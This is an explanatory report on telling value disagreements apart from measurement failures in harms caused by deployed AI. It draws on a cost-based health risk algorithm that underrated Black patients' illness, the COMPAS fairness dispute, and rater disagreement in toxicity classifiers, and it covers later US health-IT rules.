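# Telling value disagreement apart from measurement failure in harms caused by deployed AI

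## The two causes and how they differ

A deployed AI system can harm people because of the goal people set for it, even when the software runs exactly as its makers intended. This happens for two reasons. In a value disagreement, the people concerned want different outcomes from the system or weigh the same outcomes differently. In a measurement failure, they want the same outcome, but the quantity the system works with does not track it well enough. The two look alike from outside but need different remedies. A better measure can end a measurement failure, whereas a value disagreement requires some way of deciding between people who want different things.

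Suppose a city uses an AI system to decide which damaged roads to repair first, and the residents of one street complain that the system always puts them last. In one version of the story, the city and the residents both want the repairs to prevent as many injuries as possible. But the system ranks roads by the number of reports sent through a phone app, and few people on this street use the app, so a dangerous road looks safe. In another version, the system has accurate injury figures for every road. The city still wants to prevent as many injuries as possible, so it starts with the busy roads. The residents think it should start with the road that poses the highest risk to each person who uses it, even if few people do. The complaint is the same in both versions, but better data would satisfy the residents only in the first.

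### Constructs, proxies and measurement failure

Jacobs and Wallach (2021), in *Measurement and Fairness*, applied an account of measurement from the quantitative social sciences to computer systems that make decisions about people. In this account, a construct is something one wants to know or achieve but cannot observe directly, such as socioeconomic status, a person's social and economic position in relation to others. A proxy is an observable quantity that stands in for the construct, as income often does for socioeconomic status. Using income this way assumes that the two go together, an assumption that fails for an artist with a large inheritance and a small income. Jacobs and Wallach's central demand is that designers state and test such assumptions. In the city's case, the construct is the number of injuries that a repair would prevent, and the proxy is the number of reports.

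Reliability is the degree to which a measure gives the same result when the same thing is measured again. Jacobs and Wallach cite a New York teacher, Tim Clifford, whose school used a formula that rates teachers by changes in their pupils' test scores. The formula gave him 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Clifford had 26 years' experience, so his teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much.

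Validity is the degree to which a measure captures what it is said to capture. Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, give the example of models meant to predict which defendants will reoffend. Developers often train these models on records of re-arrest. Arrest rates differ by race even for crimes the groups commit at similar rates, so a model can predict re-arrest well but actual crime badly. More careful counting does not fix this problem. A reporting system for self-driving cars may record every crash and every "disengagement" (a moment when the automated system stops driving and a person takes over) without error. But *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out that the total can still be a poor guide to how safely the car drives until someone has shown how these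 events relate to safety.

A little algebra makes the difference between reliability and validity clearer. Jacobs and Wallach write the nth measurement of a person's height as

ĥₙ = h + εₙ

where h is the true height and εₙ is the error. With an ordinary ruler the errors scatter around zero, and the average of many measurements approaches h. Now take the heights that people give on dating websites. Both men and women overstate them, but men do so more often and by more. These errors do not centre on zero, so the average of a thousand of them is a very steady wrong answer. More data of the same kind can therefore compensate for low reliability and does nothing for low validity.

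Validity comes in degrees, and Jacobs and Wallach list seven kinds of evidence for it: whether the measure looks plausible, whether it covers the whole construct and nothing else, whether it agrees with established measures, whether it is measuring some other construct, whether it predicts what the construct should predict, whether it bears out what people already know about the construct, and what happens when people act on it. Comparing a measure with other measures is often the easiest check. For example, Sarah Wysocki, another teacher, received a low score from a formula of the same type, while her principal, colleagues and parents all gave her excellent reviews. But agreement between measures can be falsely reassuring, because two crime-risk scores that both rely on arrests will agree with each other and share the same fault.

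Such checks are still uncommon for AI. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review of AI benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. More than half of the benchmarks had a contested definition of what they measured, or none. For slightly less than half, the benchmark's developers reported no argument or evidence that it measured what it was meant to.

A proxy may also be good enough at first and get worse because a system pursues it. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives a small model of this, in which total value is the sum of happiness, x, and beauty, y. Limited resources mean that 2ˣ + 2ʸ can be at most 20, and neither quantity can fall below zero. Beauty is hard to measure, so the optimiser maximises x alone. If it starts from x = 3 and y = 3, it ends with x at about 4.25 and y at zero, and the total value drops from 6 to about 4.25, although about 6.64 was possible.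 If it starts from x = 2 and y = 2, it ends at the same point, but the total rises slightly, from 4 to about 4.25. Whether pursuing a proxy does harm therefore depends on the starting point and on how far the neglected good can fall. A city that paid its repair crews by the number of reports they closed might get more repairs at first, but later find that crews were filling many small potholes and leaving collapsed drains unrepaired.

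### Value disagreement

In *Facts and Values*, the philosopher C. L. Stevenson (1963) distinguished two kinds of disagreement. Two people disagree in belief when their beliefs cannot both be true, as doctors may about the cause of an illness. They disagree in attitude when one favours something that the other opposes or favours less, and neither is content to leave the other's attitude as it is. Stevenson's example is two friends who want to dine together but prefer different restaurants.

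An argument about what people want can still be a disagreement in belief. If two people dispute whether most voters will support a tax, they disagree about a fact, and a poll would settle it. A company can likewise survey its users to find out how many of them want what, but the survey cannot establish whose wishes the product should follow.

Either kind of disagreement can occur without the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* (2011) describes two hypothetical medical researchers who both want to cure a disease but disagree about whether a treatment will work. In a second case, they agree fully about what two treatments would do for two diseases but disagree about which disease should get the limited money.

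Most real disputes involve disagreement in both belief and attitude. In Stevenson's main example, a union wants higher wages and the company refuses. They disagree about facts, such as how much the cost of living has risen and what the company can afford, and they also differ in attitude. Stevenson thought the attitudes dominate for two reasons. First, they determine which facts are relevant. If the company remarks that wages were far lower fifty years ago, the union will call this beside the point, because it is unlikely to change anyone's attitude to wages now. Second, attitudes determine when the argument is over. The union stops arguing about living costs once the company agrees to pay, even if the two sides never agreed on the figures. Agreeing on every figure would not settle the dispute if the company still refused to pay.

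However, Stevenson also stressed that attitudes often depend on beliefs. A company that learns how badly its workers are living may change its mind about wages. This report therefore defines value disagreement as only the part of a disagreement in attitude that would survive agreement on all the facts. Stevenson argued that such disagreement is logically possible, since differences in temperament, upbringing or social position might lead people to different attitudes even if they shared every belief and had made no error in reasoning. Stevenson declined to say how often this happens in practice.

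### The perfect-measurement question

On this view, the test is whether the dispute would remain if everyone knew the true value of every relevant quantity. If so, the parties want different things. Otherwise, they want the same thing but lack a good measure of it.

In the version of the road example where the system ranks roads by reports, suppose the residents' street has 20 injuries a year and 5 reports, while a road by the park has 4 injuries and 60 reports. Once both sides can see the injury figures, the city moves the street up the list, and the complaint is resolved. In the other version, everyone knows that the street carries 200 journeys a day and has 2 injuries a year, while a main road carries 10,000 journeys a day and has 20 injuries. The city chooses the main road because ten times as many people get hurt there. The residents answer that their risk per journey is five times as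 high. Both statements are correct, and more data would not settle the disagreement.

The two causes can also occur together. If accurate figures move the street from last place to the middle of the list and the residents still object, the app caused part of the original complaint and the rest concerns values. The question is therefore more useful when asked about each part of a dispute separately.

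Nobody can supply perfect measurements, so whether a disagreement would survive them is a judgement about a hypothetical case, and it is easy to get wrong. Philosophers face the same difficulty in identifying what Tersman's survey *Moral Disagreement* (2021) calls "radical" moral disagreements, which would persist even if nobody lacked evidence or reasoned badly. Many apparent examples turn out to rest on disagreements about facts. People who disagree about the death penalty, for instance, often hold different beliefs about its effects. Some evidence does suggest that radical disagreements exist, though. Richard Brandt's 1954 study of the Hopi people found differences from white Americans in basic moral attitudes that Brandt could not trace to different factual beliefs. Later work on attitudes to violent retaliation in the American South also supports this view, but the philosophers who use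 it to argue for radical disagreement call their conclusion tentative. A long and bitter dispute is therefore weak evidence of a value disagreement, since people can also argue for years because no one has the facts.

The perfect-measurement question resembles a thought experiment in *The Honest Broker* (2007), by the political scientist Roger Pielke. He asks readers to imagine fifty people in an auditorium who hear that a tornado is coming, and then the same people deciding whether to permit abortion in their community. Information about the tornado's path settles what the group should do, but no amount of information would bring the two sides together on abortion. A reviewer in American Scientist (2008) objected that the boundary between the two kinds of decision moves as knowledge grows. In the reviewer's example, a new laboratory technique might remove the need for the embryos at the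 center of the stem cell debate. The objection is sound, although the technique in that example changes the available options and not anyone's values. An answer to the perfect-measurement question therefore holds only for the options that people have when they ask it.

### Three axes of misalignment

*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) uses a different framework, which starts from the principal-agent problem in economics. A principal, such as a company's owners, gives a task to an agent, such as a manager. Things can go wrong because the agent has other aims or because the principal cannot see what the agent is doing. In LaCroix's version, the principals are people and the agent is an AI system. The system has no aims of its own, only an objective function, the formula its developers built it to maximise. Misalignment can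 then arise along three axes.

The objectives axis concerns the gap between that formula and the real goal. LaCroix's example is predictive policing. The stated goal is to reduce crime, and the system uses records of past arrests to forecast where crime will occur. But arrests reflect where the police have patrolled. Heavy patrols in a district produce more arrests, which raise the district's forecast and bring more patrols.

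Problems on the information axis arise because people cannot observe or check what the system does. LaCroix takes three forms of this problem from economics: nobody can verify whether a result meets the goal, the system's internal operations are hidden, or the people who adopt the system do not know its real abilities. Any of these can cause harm even if the objective is perfect.

The principals axis concerns whose goals count. LaCroix distinguishes "shareholders" (here including developers, companies, regulators and users) from "stakeholders" (everyone the system affects). A system can serve one group well and the other badly, for instance by maximising a company's profit at the expense of public welfare.

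Measurement failure covers two of these axes. A bad proxy, such as arrests or app reports, belongs on the objectives axis. An unverifiable result belongs on the information axis. For example, if the city keeps no record of injuries after the repairs, the city and its residents may want the same thing and still be unable to tell whether they are getting it. Value disagreement belongs on the principals axis.

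LaCroix's axes do not match the two causes exactly. LaCroix places both the choice of target and the technical work of encoding it on the objectives axis, whereas this report counts a dispute over the target as a value disagreement. LaCroix also describes failures on the principals axis as conflicts over authority and representation, not only over values. Even with perfect measurement, the residents might share the city's aim, accept its figures, and still object that nobody consulted them.

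LaCroix challenges any attempt at diagnosis by arguing that no one can measure how far a system falls short of a sufficiently complex goal. Anyone who could measure the gap between the proxy and the true goal, LaCroix reasons, could use that measure to build a better proxy. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone will produce a complete score for alignment, but showing that a particular proxy is bad takes much less evidence. Hospital records of injuries on fifty streets would be enough to show that app reports are misleading, even though fifty streets are too few to rank every road in the city.

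### Causes that are neither

Some harms have other causes, and the perfect-measurement question alone will not pick them out.

Ordinary prediction error is easy to confuse with measurement failure because, in the thought experiment, perfect knowledge would remove both. Even a model that predicts the right thing is sometimes wrong. For example, a model that predicts injuries from good injury records will still miss the road that breaks up in an unexpected frost. To tell the two apart, one has to compare the predictions with the quantity the model was built to predict. If they are far off, the model is weak. If they are close and the harm occurs anyway, the proxy is the more likely cause. Jacobs and Wallach similarly distinguish a measure's validity from its success at predicting new cases of the same data, which is what computer scientists usually test.

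Neglect is another cause of harm. The parties agree and a sound measure is available or easy to find, but no one does the work to find or apply it. Neglect can closely resemble measurement failure, as it did in the British benefits system Universal Credit. According to Human Rights Watch, the system added up a claimant's wages over a one-month window that began when the person applied. Someone paid £1,000 on 30 March and again on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month, which reduced their benefit. The measure of income was faulty, but Jacobs and Wallach note that a basic reliability check, moving the start of the window to see whether the result changed, might have revealed the fault before it hurt anyone. If an organisation habitually skips such simple checks, correcting one formula will not prevent similar errors.

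The last case is an owner who knowingly pursues a goal other than the stated one. Suppose the city says it ranks roads by injuries but in fact favours districts that voted for the mayor. As with a value disagreement, perfect measurement would not end the dispute. But no one is openly defending the other goal, and the city may never have disputed that injuries should come first. The residents therefore need proof of what the system maximises and someone with the power to act on it, not a debate with the city about priorities.

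### Agreement in words only

Value disagreements are hardest to notice when both sides use the same word. The parties may agree in words only, endorsing a term such as "fair" or "qualified" but meaning different outcomes by it. The city council could vote unanimously to repair "the most dangerous roads first" when the city meant the roads with the most injuries in total and residents meant those with the highest risk per journey. The disagreement would stay hidden until the first list of repairs came out, and then it would look like a fault in the system.

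Jacobs and Wallach find this pattern in the argument over COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Journalists showed that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants, and called it unfair. Its developer, Northpointe, replied that it was fair because a high-risk rating meant the same probability of a new offence for both groups.

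Both can be right, as an invented example shows. Suppose there are two groups of 100 defendants, and 50 people in group A and 20 in group B go on to reoffend. In each group, the score flags 80% of the people who will reoffend, and 80% of the people it flags do reoffend. It then flags 50 people in group A, 10 of them wrongly, and 20 in group B, 4 of them wrongly. A flag is equally likely to be correct in both groups, as Northpointe required. But among the people who don't reoffend, the score flags 10 of 50 (20%) in group A and 4 of 80 (5%) in group B. Several researchers have proved that a score of this kind cannot in general satisfy both standards when the groups reoffend at different rates.

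People can know every number in that example and still disagree about which standard is fair. Jacobs and Wallach conclude that debates over definitions of fairness look like debates about measurement but are really about values, although they grant that measurement also involves values. COMPAS itself raised a value disagreement and also had a measurement failure, because it counted a new arrest as a new crime.

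The word "safety" works in a similar way in AI research. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) observes that the term can unite a community around shared goals, while conflicts between values appear only in concrete cases. In tests for hate speech, for example, whether a sentence is harmful or protected expression can depend on who says it and to whom.

When people agree on a word but not on its meaning, it is also harder to establish a system's validity before asking whether it fits people's values. Coston and colleagues recommend that order because they consider fit very difficult to judge while nobody knows what the system really predicts. The order is reasonable, but validity has to be tested against a construct, and a word with two meanings gives two constructs. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, suggest a remedy. They separate the "background concept",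 the whole range of meanings that people attach to a term, from the "systematized concept", one explicit definition that says what to look for. Designers choose a method of measurement only after writing that definition. For text that demeans social groups, the definition might list particular patterns, such as comparing a group to an animal or a disease. People who are not engineers can read such a list and object that it leaves out common slurs, which would be much harder to do with a finished classifier.

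## Health need measured by spending

Many American hospitals and insurers run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complicated illnesses extra help, such as a dedicated nurse and more primary care appointments. The help is expensive, so hospitals and insurers use algorithms to find the patients who should get it. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues showed that one of the most widely used algorithms passed over Black patients who were sicker than the white patients it selected. The researchers had the algorithm's inputs, its predictions, the quantity its developers had trained it to predict, and records of the patients' later health, whereas outside researchers usually have to guess how a commercial algorithm works.

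### Why the algorithm predicted cost

The programmes were meant for the patients who would benefit most. Benefit is hard to predict because it requires estimating how each patient would fare with and without the programme. Health systems therefore assumed that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most, and asked developers to predict future need.

Hospital databases don't record future health need, but insurers keep careful records of what they pay. The developers used spending as a proxy for need, the construct they wanted to measure. They trained the algorithm to predict a patient's total medical spending in the coming year from the previous year's insurance claims, which list diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs. They left race out of the inputs.

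Measuring health need by spending seemed reasonable, because sick people generally cost more and one aim of the programmes was to save money. It was also standard practice. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms, it judged them by how accurately they predicted cost. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers applied tools of this type to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

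### Equal costs, unequal illness

Obermeyer and colleagues studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients, all insured, at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically put forward patients with scores above the 97th percentile and referred those above the 55th to their own doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

The researchers asked whether the same score meant the same thing for both groups. In symbols, an unbiased score satisfies

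E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White]

where R is the score, Y is the outcome of interest and E stands for the average. When Y was cost, the two sides were nearly equal. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. Ordinary prediction error therefore does not explain the harm.

When the outcome measured was illness, Black patients fared worse than white patients with the same risk score. At the 97th percentile of risk, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that, at any given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia.

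Both results can be true because the health system spent less on Black patients who were equally ill. The difference was $1,801 a year among patients with the same number of chronic conditions and $1,144 among those with the same specific illnesses. Black patients had fewer operations and specialist visits but more emergency care and dialysis, as one would expect if treatment often came late. An algorithm that predicted these costs accurately was bound to underestimate how ill Black patients were.

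Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the spending gap. Even insured patients may struggle to reach a clinic or get time off work, doctors may treat Black patients differently, and many Black patients distrust the health system. In one randomised trial, Black patients took up more of the recommended preventive care when their doctor was Black.

To estimate how many people the bias affected, the researchers simulated a list without it. They replaced healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, and stopped when the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients on the list rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The 46.5% is not a forecast of what a better algorithm would achieve, because the simulation used the illnesses patients actually had, which a model can only predict, and never brought in sicker white patients from below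 the cut-off.

### The label-swap test

To find out whether a different proxy would do less harm, Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the same patients with the same method, changing only the label, which is the quantity a model learns to predict. One model predicted total cost, another predicted the avoidable cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year. The researchers tested each model on patients left out of the training data and looked at the 3% with the highest scores.

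| Label | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The share of Black patients almost doubled from the first model to the last. The last model was also the best at finding illness, so fairness between the groups did not conflict with the stated goal.

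The same experiment can help diagnose other systems. In a label-swap test, investigators keep the stated goal fixed, train the system on several plausible proxies for it, and check whether the harm changes. If the harm shrinks and the system serves the goal at least as well as before, the old proxy caused the portion of the harm that went away. If the harm is much the same with every proxy the parties accept, the cause is probably something else, such as a disagreement about the goal.

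The test is less reliable when all the candidate proxies share a fault. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) describes a model trained to predict whether a doctor has diagnosed diabetes. People who seldom see a doctor are less likely to get a diagnosis, and Black patients visit primary care doctors less often than white patients with similar health. The model underestimated the risk of diabetes for every group, but especially for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. The count of chronic conditions in the hospital study also relied on diagnoses, but missed diagnoses would make Black patients look healthier than they were. The true gap in illness was therefore probably larger than the one the researchers measured.

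Changing a model's inputs can also reduce the harm. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) revisited the hospital case and compared simple and complex models trained to predict cost. It concluded that when only a proxy label is available, leaving out some inputs can make a model both more accurate about need and fairer. Past spending, for instance, may help to predict future spending partly because it reflects how easily someone gets care, which has little to do with how much care they need. The choice of inputs can therefore affect how biased a model is, even if a model aimed at a biased proxy will be biased whatever its inputs, as the *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* by Obermeyer and others warns. The playbook, quoted in *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021), advises developers to focus on the target.

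### Was the goal to save money?

The label-swap test assumes that the owner's stated goal is the real one. If the owner wanted something else, the harm might come from a value disagreement. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) notes that some developers predict cost as a stand-in for need, while others want to find expensive patients so they can cut spending. For the second group, a model that predicts cost accurately works as intended, so people who object to the result disagree with the goal.

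Optum, the UnitedHealth Group company that sold the algorithm as part of its Impact Pro product, gave some support to this reading. *Population health tools may exacerbate health disparities* (2019) quotes an Optum spokesman thanking the researchers for confirming that the model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". But the article also reports that Optum marketed Impact Pro as a way to find the people who would benefit most from care programmes.

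Even if the owner cared only about money, total cost was a poor choice of label, because a programme can only save costs that it can prevent. A patient who needs an expensive operation whatever happens will have a high predicted cost, but enrolling them will save little. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, care management saves money mainly by preventing the crises that put people in hospital, and it increases spending on primary care and help at home. An owner who wanted savings should therefore have predicted avoidable cost.

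Training the model on avoidable cost instead of total cost would alone have raised the share of Black patients in the top group from 14.1% to 21.0%, more than half of the increase that came from predicting chronic conditions. This part of the harm was a measurement failure whether the owner wanted better health or lower bills. Only the rest of the increase, from 21.0% to 26.7%, could depend on which goal the owner valued more. Even there, the two goals conflicted only modestly. The model trained on chronic conditions captured 18.2% of avoidable costs, almost as much as the 18.7% for the model trained on total cost, although the model trained on avoidable cost captured 21.5%.

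Total cost is the right label for only one purpose, budgeting. When a contract makes a health system bear part of the cost of its patients' care, managers want to know how much those patients will cost, whether or not the costs are preventable. A model built for budgeting can predict this well and still cause harm when a hospital uses it to allocate nurses. Cynthia Burghard, an industry analyst quoted in the 2019 article, blamed this kind of decision rather than the tool. Her view has some merit, but it would excuse the seller only if the seller had described the score as a budget forecast.

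### The offer test

An owner's response to a better measure is stronger evidence of its goal than its statements are. In an offer test, someone offers the owner a better measure of the stated goal at little cost and sees whether it adopts the measure. An owner that shares the goal has good reason to accept. Refusal suggests a different goal, although neglect or the expense of switching can look the same.

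Partners HealthCare, a Boston hospital group, came close to passing this test before the study appeared. Its staff mapped the patients with high scores and found that many lived in wealthy neighbourhoods. They kept the algorithm but added information about chronic conditions, missed appointments and emergency visits, and left the final choice to primary care doctors. In 2019 Partners switched to a tool that used only chronic conditions. Christine Vogeli, its director of evaluation and a co-author of the hospital study, said that Partners was looking for patients who needed more intensive care, not just expensive ones. Her role in the study means Partners was not a typical customer, but its conduct still fits a buyer that wanted to measure need and had a poor tool for it.

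Obermeyer and colleagues took their finished analysis to the algorithm's developer, which repeated it on 3,695,943 insured patients across the country. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The two teams then kept the existing inputs and training process but changed the prediction target from cost to an index that combined health and cost. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84%. The researchers were not paid, so the company got a better measure, tested on its own data, for very little money.

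In a 2019 news report that the AI Incident Database reproduces, Optum said it appreciated the research but called the conclusion "misleading". It said the cost model was only one of several things that hospitals were meant to consider, and that the doctor's expertise was the most important. By the hospital's own figures, though, its doctors corrected only a small part of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of the people who entered the programme. They would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had enrolled patients at random from each score band at the same rates, and 29.2% if it had enrolled those with the worst predicted health.

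Regulatory pressure also makes an offer test harder to interpret here. Government Technology reported that on 25 October 2019 New York's financial and health regulators told UnitedHealth to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it. A company that cared only about cost might adopt the new measure to satisfy the regulators, so adoption would have revealed little about its goals, and less than refusal would have.

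At a Senate Finance Committee hearing in February 2024, printed as *Artificial Intelligence and Health Care* (2026), Obermeyer described the company's first response as very positive but said it was unclear whether it was now selling the rebuilt algorithm or the original. None of the companies with similar products had publicly disavowed them. In his written testimony, *AI will transform medicine and the health care system* (2024), Obermeyer added that many of the biased algorithms remained in use and that many developers still presented predictions of cost as predictions of "health risks" or "health needs".

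Better proxies were on the market by then. In 2020 the actuarial firm Milliman tested two of its own Medicare models (Medicare is the federal insurance programme mainly for older people). The models relied on diagnoses, and Milliman found no racial bias in them by the definition used in the hospital study. This is weak evidence because Milliman was testing its own products, but it suggests that alternatives to cost were practical.

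The original harm was most likely mainly a measurement failure. The label-swap results point to one even if the goal was to save money, and at least one hospital group replaced the cost score with a tool based on illness. This may not be true of later years. A developer could have chosen cost in good faith before 2019, but one that kept selling a cost score as a measure of need after the problem was public was either neglecting a known fault or pursuing another goal.

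### US rules in 2025 and 2026

At the 2024 hearing, Obermeyer asked Congress to make developers state exactly what their algorithms predict, so that no one could sell a prediction of cost as a prediction of need. Federal rules moved toward this and then back. Fierce Healthcare's *As AI adoption in healthcare grows, Senate lawmakers weigh regulation, payment approaches* describes an early 2024 memo in which the Medicare agency told private Medicare Advantage insurers to check algorithms for bias before using them.

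A broader duty of disclosure began in January 2025. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), makers of federally certified health-record software had to give users 31 facts about any predictive tool the software offered. These included the tool's intended use, the data it was trained on, and how its developers had validated it. A hospital with those facts would have had a fair chance of noticing that a "risk" score was a forecast of spending.

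In October 2026 the federal office for health information technology removed that duty by eliminating these "model cards" for decision-support tools (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). The agency had scaled back its December 2025 proposal (Landi, 2026, *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*), but the final version still ended the disclosures. The rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), presents the changes as a way to reduce the burden on developers and health-care providers. It takes effect 60 days after publication, in late December 2026, apart from some provisions that start on 1 January 2027.

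Another change in 2026 affects what the government can do about a biased tool. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act forbids racial discrimination in programmes that receive federal money. KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes a new rule under which the federal health department no longer uses disparate impact to establish discrimination. Under that doctrine, a neutral practice can be unlawful because of its unequal effects. The doctrine matters most in cases like the cost algorithm, where the developers had left race out and no one had shown that they meant to disadvantage Black patients.

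Obermeyer's 2024 testimony appears to be the latest public account of how widely health systems still use cost-based scores. Once the disclosure duty ends, a hospital that wants to know what such a score predicts will generally have to ask the seller or test the score against its own patients' records.

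## Toxic comments: inconsistent raters, stable disagreement and misread dialect

In the hospital case, researchers could compare spending with diagnoses and blood tests. There is no such check for online comments, because whether a comment is toxic depends at least partly on how people take it. Developers who want software to detect toxic comments therefore have to ask people, who often give different answers. Some differences are slips, and others reflect different views of what is acceptable. One way to tell them apart is to ask the same people the same question twice.

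### From ratings to labels

A toxicity classifier gives each comment a score, and websites use the score to hide comments, delete them or send them to a moderator. It can do harm by silencing people who said nothing wrong or by leaving abuse in place. The best-known example is Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, according to *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), and its users included the New York Times. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* lists the service's last day as 31 December 2026.

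To build a classifier, developers pay several people to rate each comment, usually through a crowdsourcing site. They then merge the ratings, most often by majority vote. If six of ten raters call a comment toxic, the developers label it "toxic" and discard the other four ratings. They train a model on most of the merged labels and test it on the rest. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* that this practice assumes every comment has one correct label, which the majority will usually find.

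Discarded answers are common. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines HateXplain, a collection of posts that raters sorted into categories such as hate speech and offensive language. Raters disagreed about 48.7% of the 15,383 training posts. In 42.6% of 950 disputed test posts, they disagreed only over whether the post was hateful or merely offensive. The paper interprets this as a sign that raters draw the line in different places. That may be right, but the disagreement could also come from inconsistent raters, because undecided raters are most likely to change their answers from one day to another on borderline posts.

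### The disagreement deconvolution

Developers often report a classifier's success as its ROC AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that it gives a randomly chosen toxic comment a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The best published model reached 0.95 on a dataset Jigsaw released of 1.8 million comments, each rated by 4 to 10 people.

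In *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (2021), Gordon, Zhou and colleagues argued that such scores are misleading because they measure agreement with the merged labels rather than with people. They proposed scoring a classifier against each rater's "primary label", the answer the rater would give most often if they judged the same comment many times without remembering earlier answers.

The method starts by estimating the flip rate, p, which is how often a rater gives an answer other than their usual one. Nobody can observe a flip directly, but contradictions are visible. A rater who judges a comment twice gives two different answers when exactly one of them is a flip, so the rate of contradiction, r, is

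r = 2p(1 − p), which gives p = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2

Jigsaw's data contained 100,696 repeat ratings. Few comments had enough for a separate estimate, so Gordon and colleagues grouped the comments into 20 bands by how raters had split. In the band that includes comments with a 60–40 split, raters contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, which implies a flip rate of 17.6%. The average flip rate across the dataset was 12.2%.

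The next step corrects the split on each comment. If s is the share of raters whose usual answer is "toxic", the share who actually give that answer is s(1 − p) + (1 − s)p. Solving for s gives

s = (observed share − p) / (1 − 2p)

For a comment that 60% of raters called toxic, s is (0.6 − 0.176) / (1 − 0.352), or about 65%. Flips push a split towards 50–50, so removing them makes the majority larger.

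Lastly, Gordon and colleagues drew ten labels for each comment from the corrected split and scored the classifier against all ten. Under this scoring, a classifier that calls this comment toxic is right for about 65% of raters and wrong for 35%, whereas the usual test would have counted it as right.

Gordon and colleagues applied the test to an imaginary classifier that always predicts the majority's answer. Its ROC AUC would be a perfect 1 against the merged labels, but was 0.73 against the raters' usual labels. The study's headline fall from 0.95 to 0.73 therefore compares the best published score with this imaginary classifier's score. When they tested a real model, its score fell from 0.973 to 0.726. It did almost as well as the imaginary classifier, so predicting the merged labels better would have raised the second score very little.

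The perfect predictor did worst on the comments that people objected to. It matched only 49% of the cases in which a rater's usual answer was "toxic", because in the rest that rater was in the minority. A classifier that estimated the share of people who object to each comment could rank comments better than one that gives only the majority's answer. But, as Gordon and colleagues note, a website must still remove a comment or leave it up, and someone will disagree with the decision.

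The table shows how much of the shortfall came from inconsistent raters by giving the perfect predictor's score before and after the correction for flips, for toxic comments and four other tasks.

| Task | Score against raw individual ratings | Score against raters' usual labels |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments (ROC AUC) | 0.697 | 0.734 |
| Credibility of articles (accuracy) | 49.1% | 62.6% |
| Adult content on web pages (accuracy) | 79.1% | 79.5% |
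| Objects in photographs (accuracy) | 90.1% | 91.1% |
| Meaning of a word in a sentence (accuracy) | 98.7% | 99.7% |

For toxic comments, the correction closed only about an eighth of the gap between 0.697 and a perfect score. Most of the disagreement was therefore stable, meaning it remained after the researchers removed each rater's own inconsistency. Inconsistency mattered more in judgements of credibility, where the correction closed about a quarter of the gap. That result is less certain because the credibility data had no repeat ratings, so Gordon and colleagues inferred the flip rate from how well a statistical model predicted each rater's answers.

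The 0.73 is also an estimate. To check it, the researchers used 2,662 cases in which someone had rated the same comment at least three times, and took the person's most frequent answer as their usual label. The true flip rate in these cases was 10.1%, close to the method's estimate of 11.2%. But the correction moved the ROC AUC only 36% of the way from its value on single ratings to its value on the usual labels. This suggests that the method removes too little inconsistency and that the real ceiling is higher. The researchers' alternative estimate, which does not use repeat ratings, was 0.81, still well below 0.95.

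### The repeat-rating test

The same reasoning gives a simple test that needs no classifier, called a repeat-rating test. Investigators ask raters to judge some items twice, calculate how often two raters would differ through inconsistency alone, and compare this with how often two raters actually differ.

Suppose raters contradict themselves on 18% of repeated comments. The formula above gives a flip rate of 10%. Two raters who share the same usual answer will differ when exactly one of them flips, which happens on 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of comments. Two raters with opposite usual answers will differ unless exactly one of them flips, so they differ on 82%. If two randomly chosen raters differ 34% of the time, and t is the share of pairs who truly disagree, then

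0.34 = 0.18(1 − t) + 0.82t

and t = 0.16 / 0.64 = 25%. Simply subtracting 18% from 34% would give 16%, which is too low, because flips can hide a real disagreement as well as create a false one.

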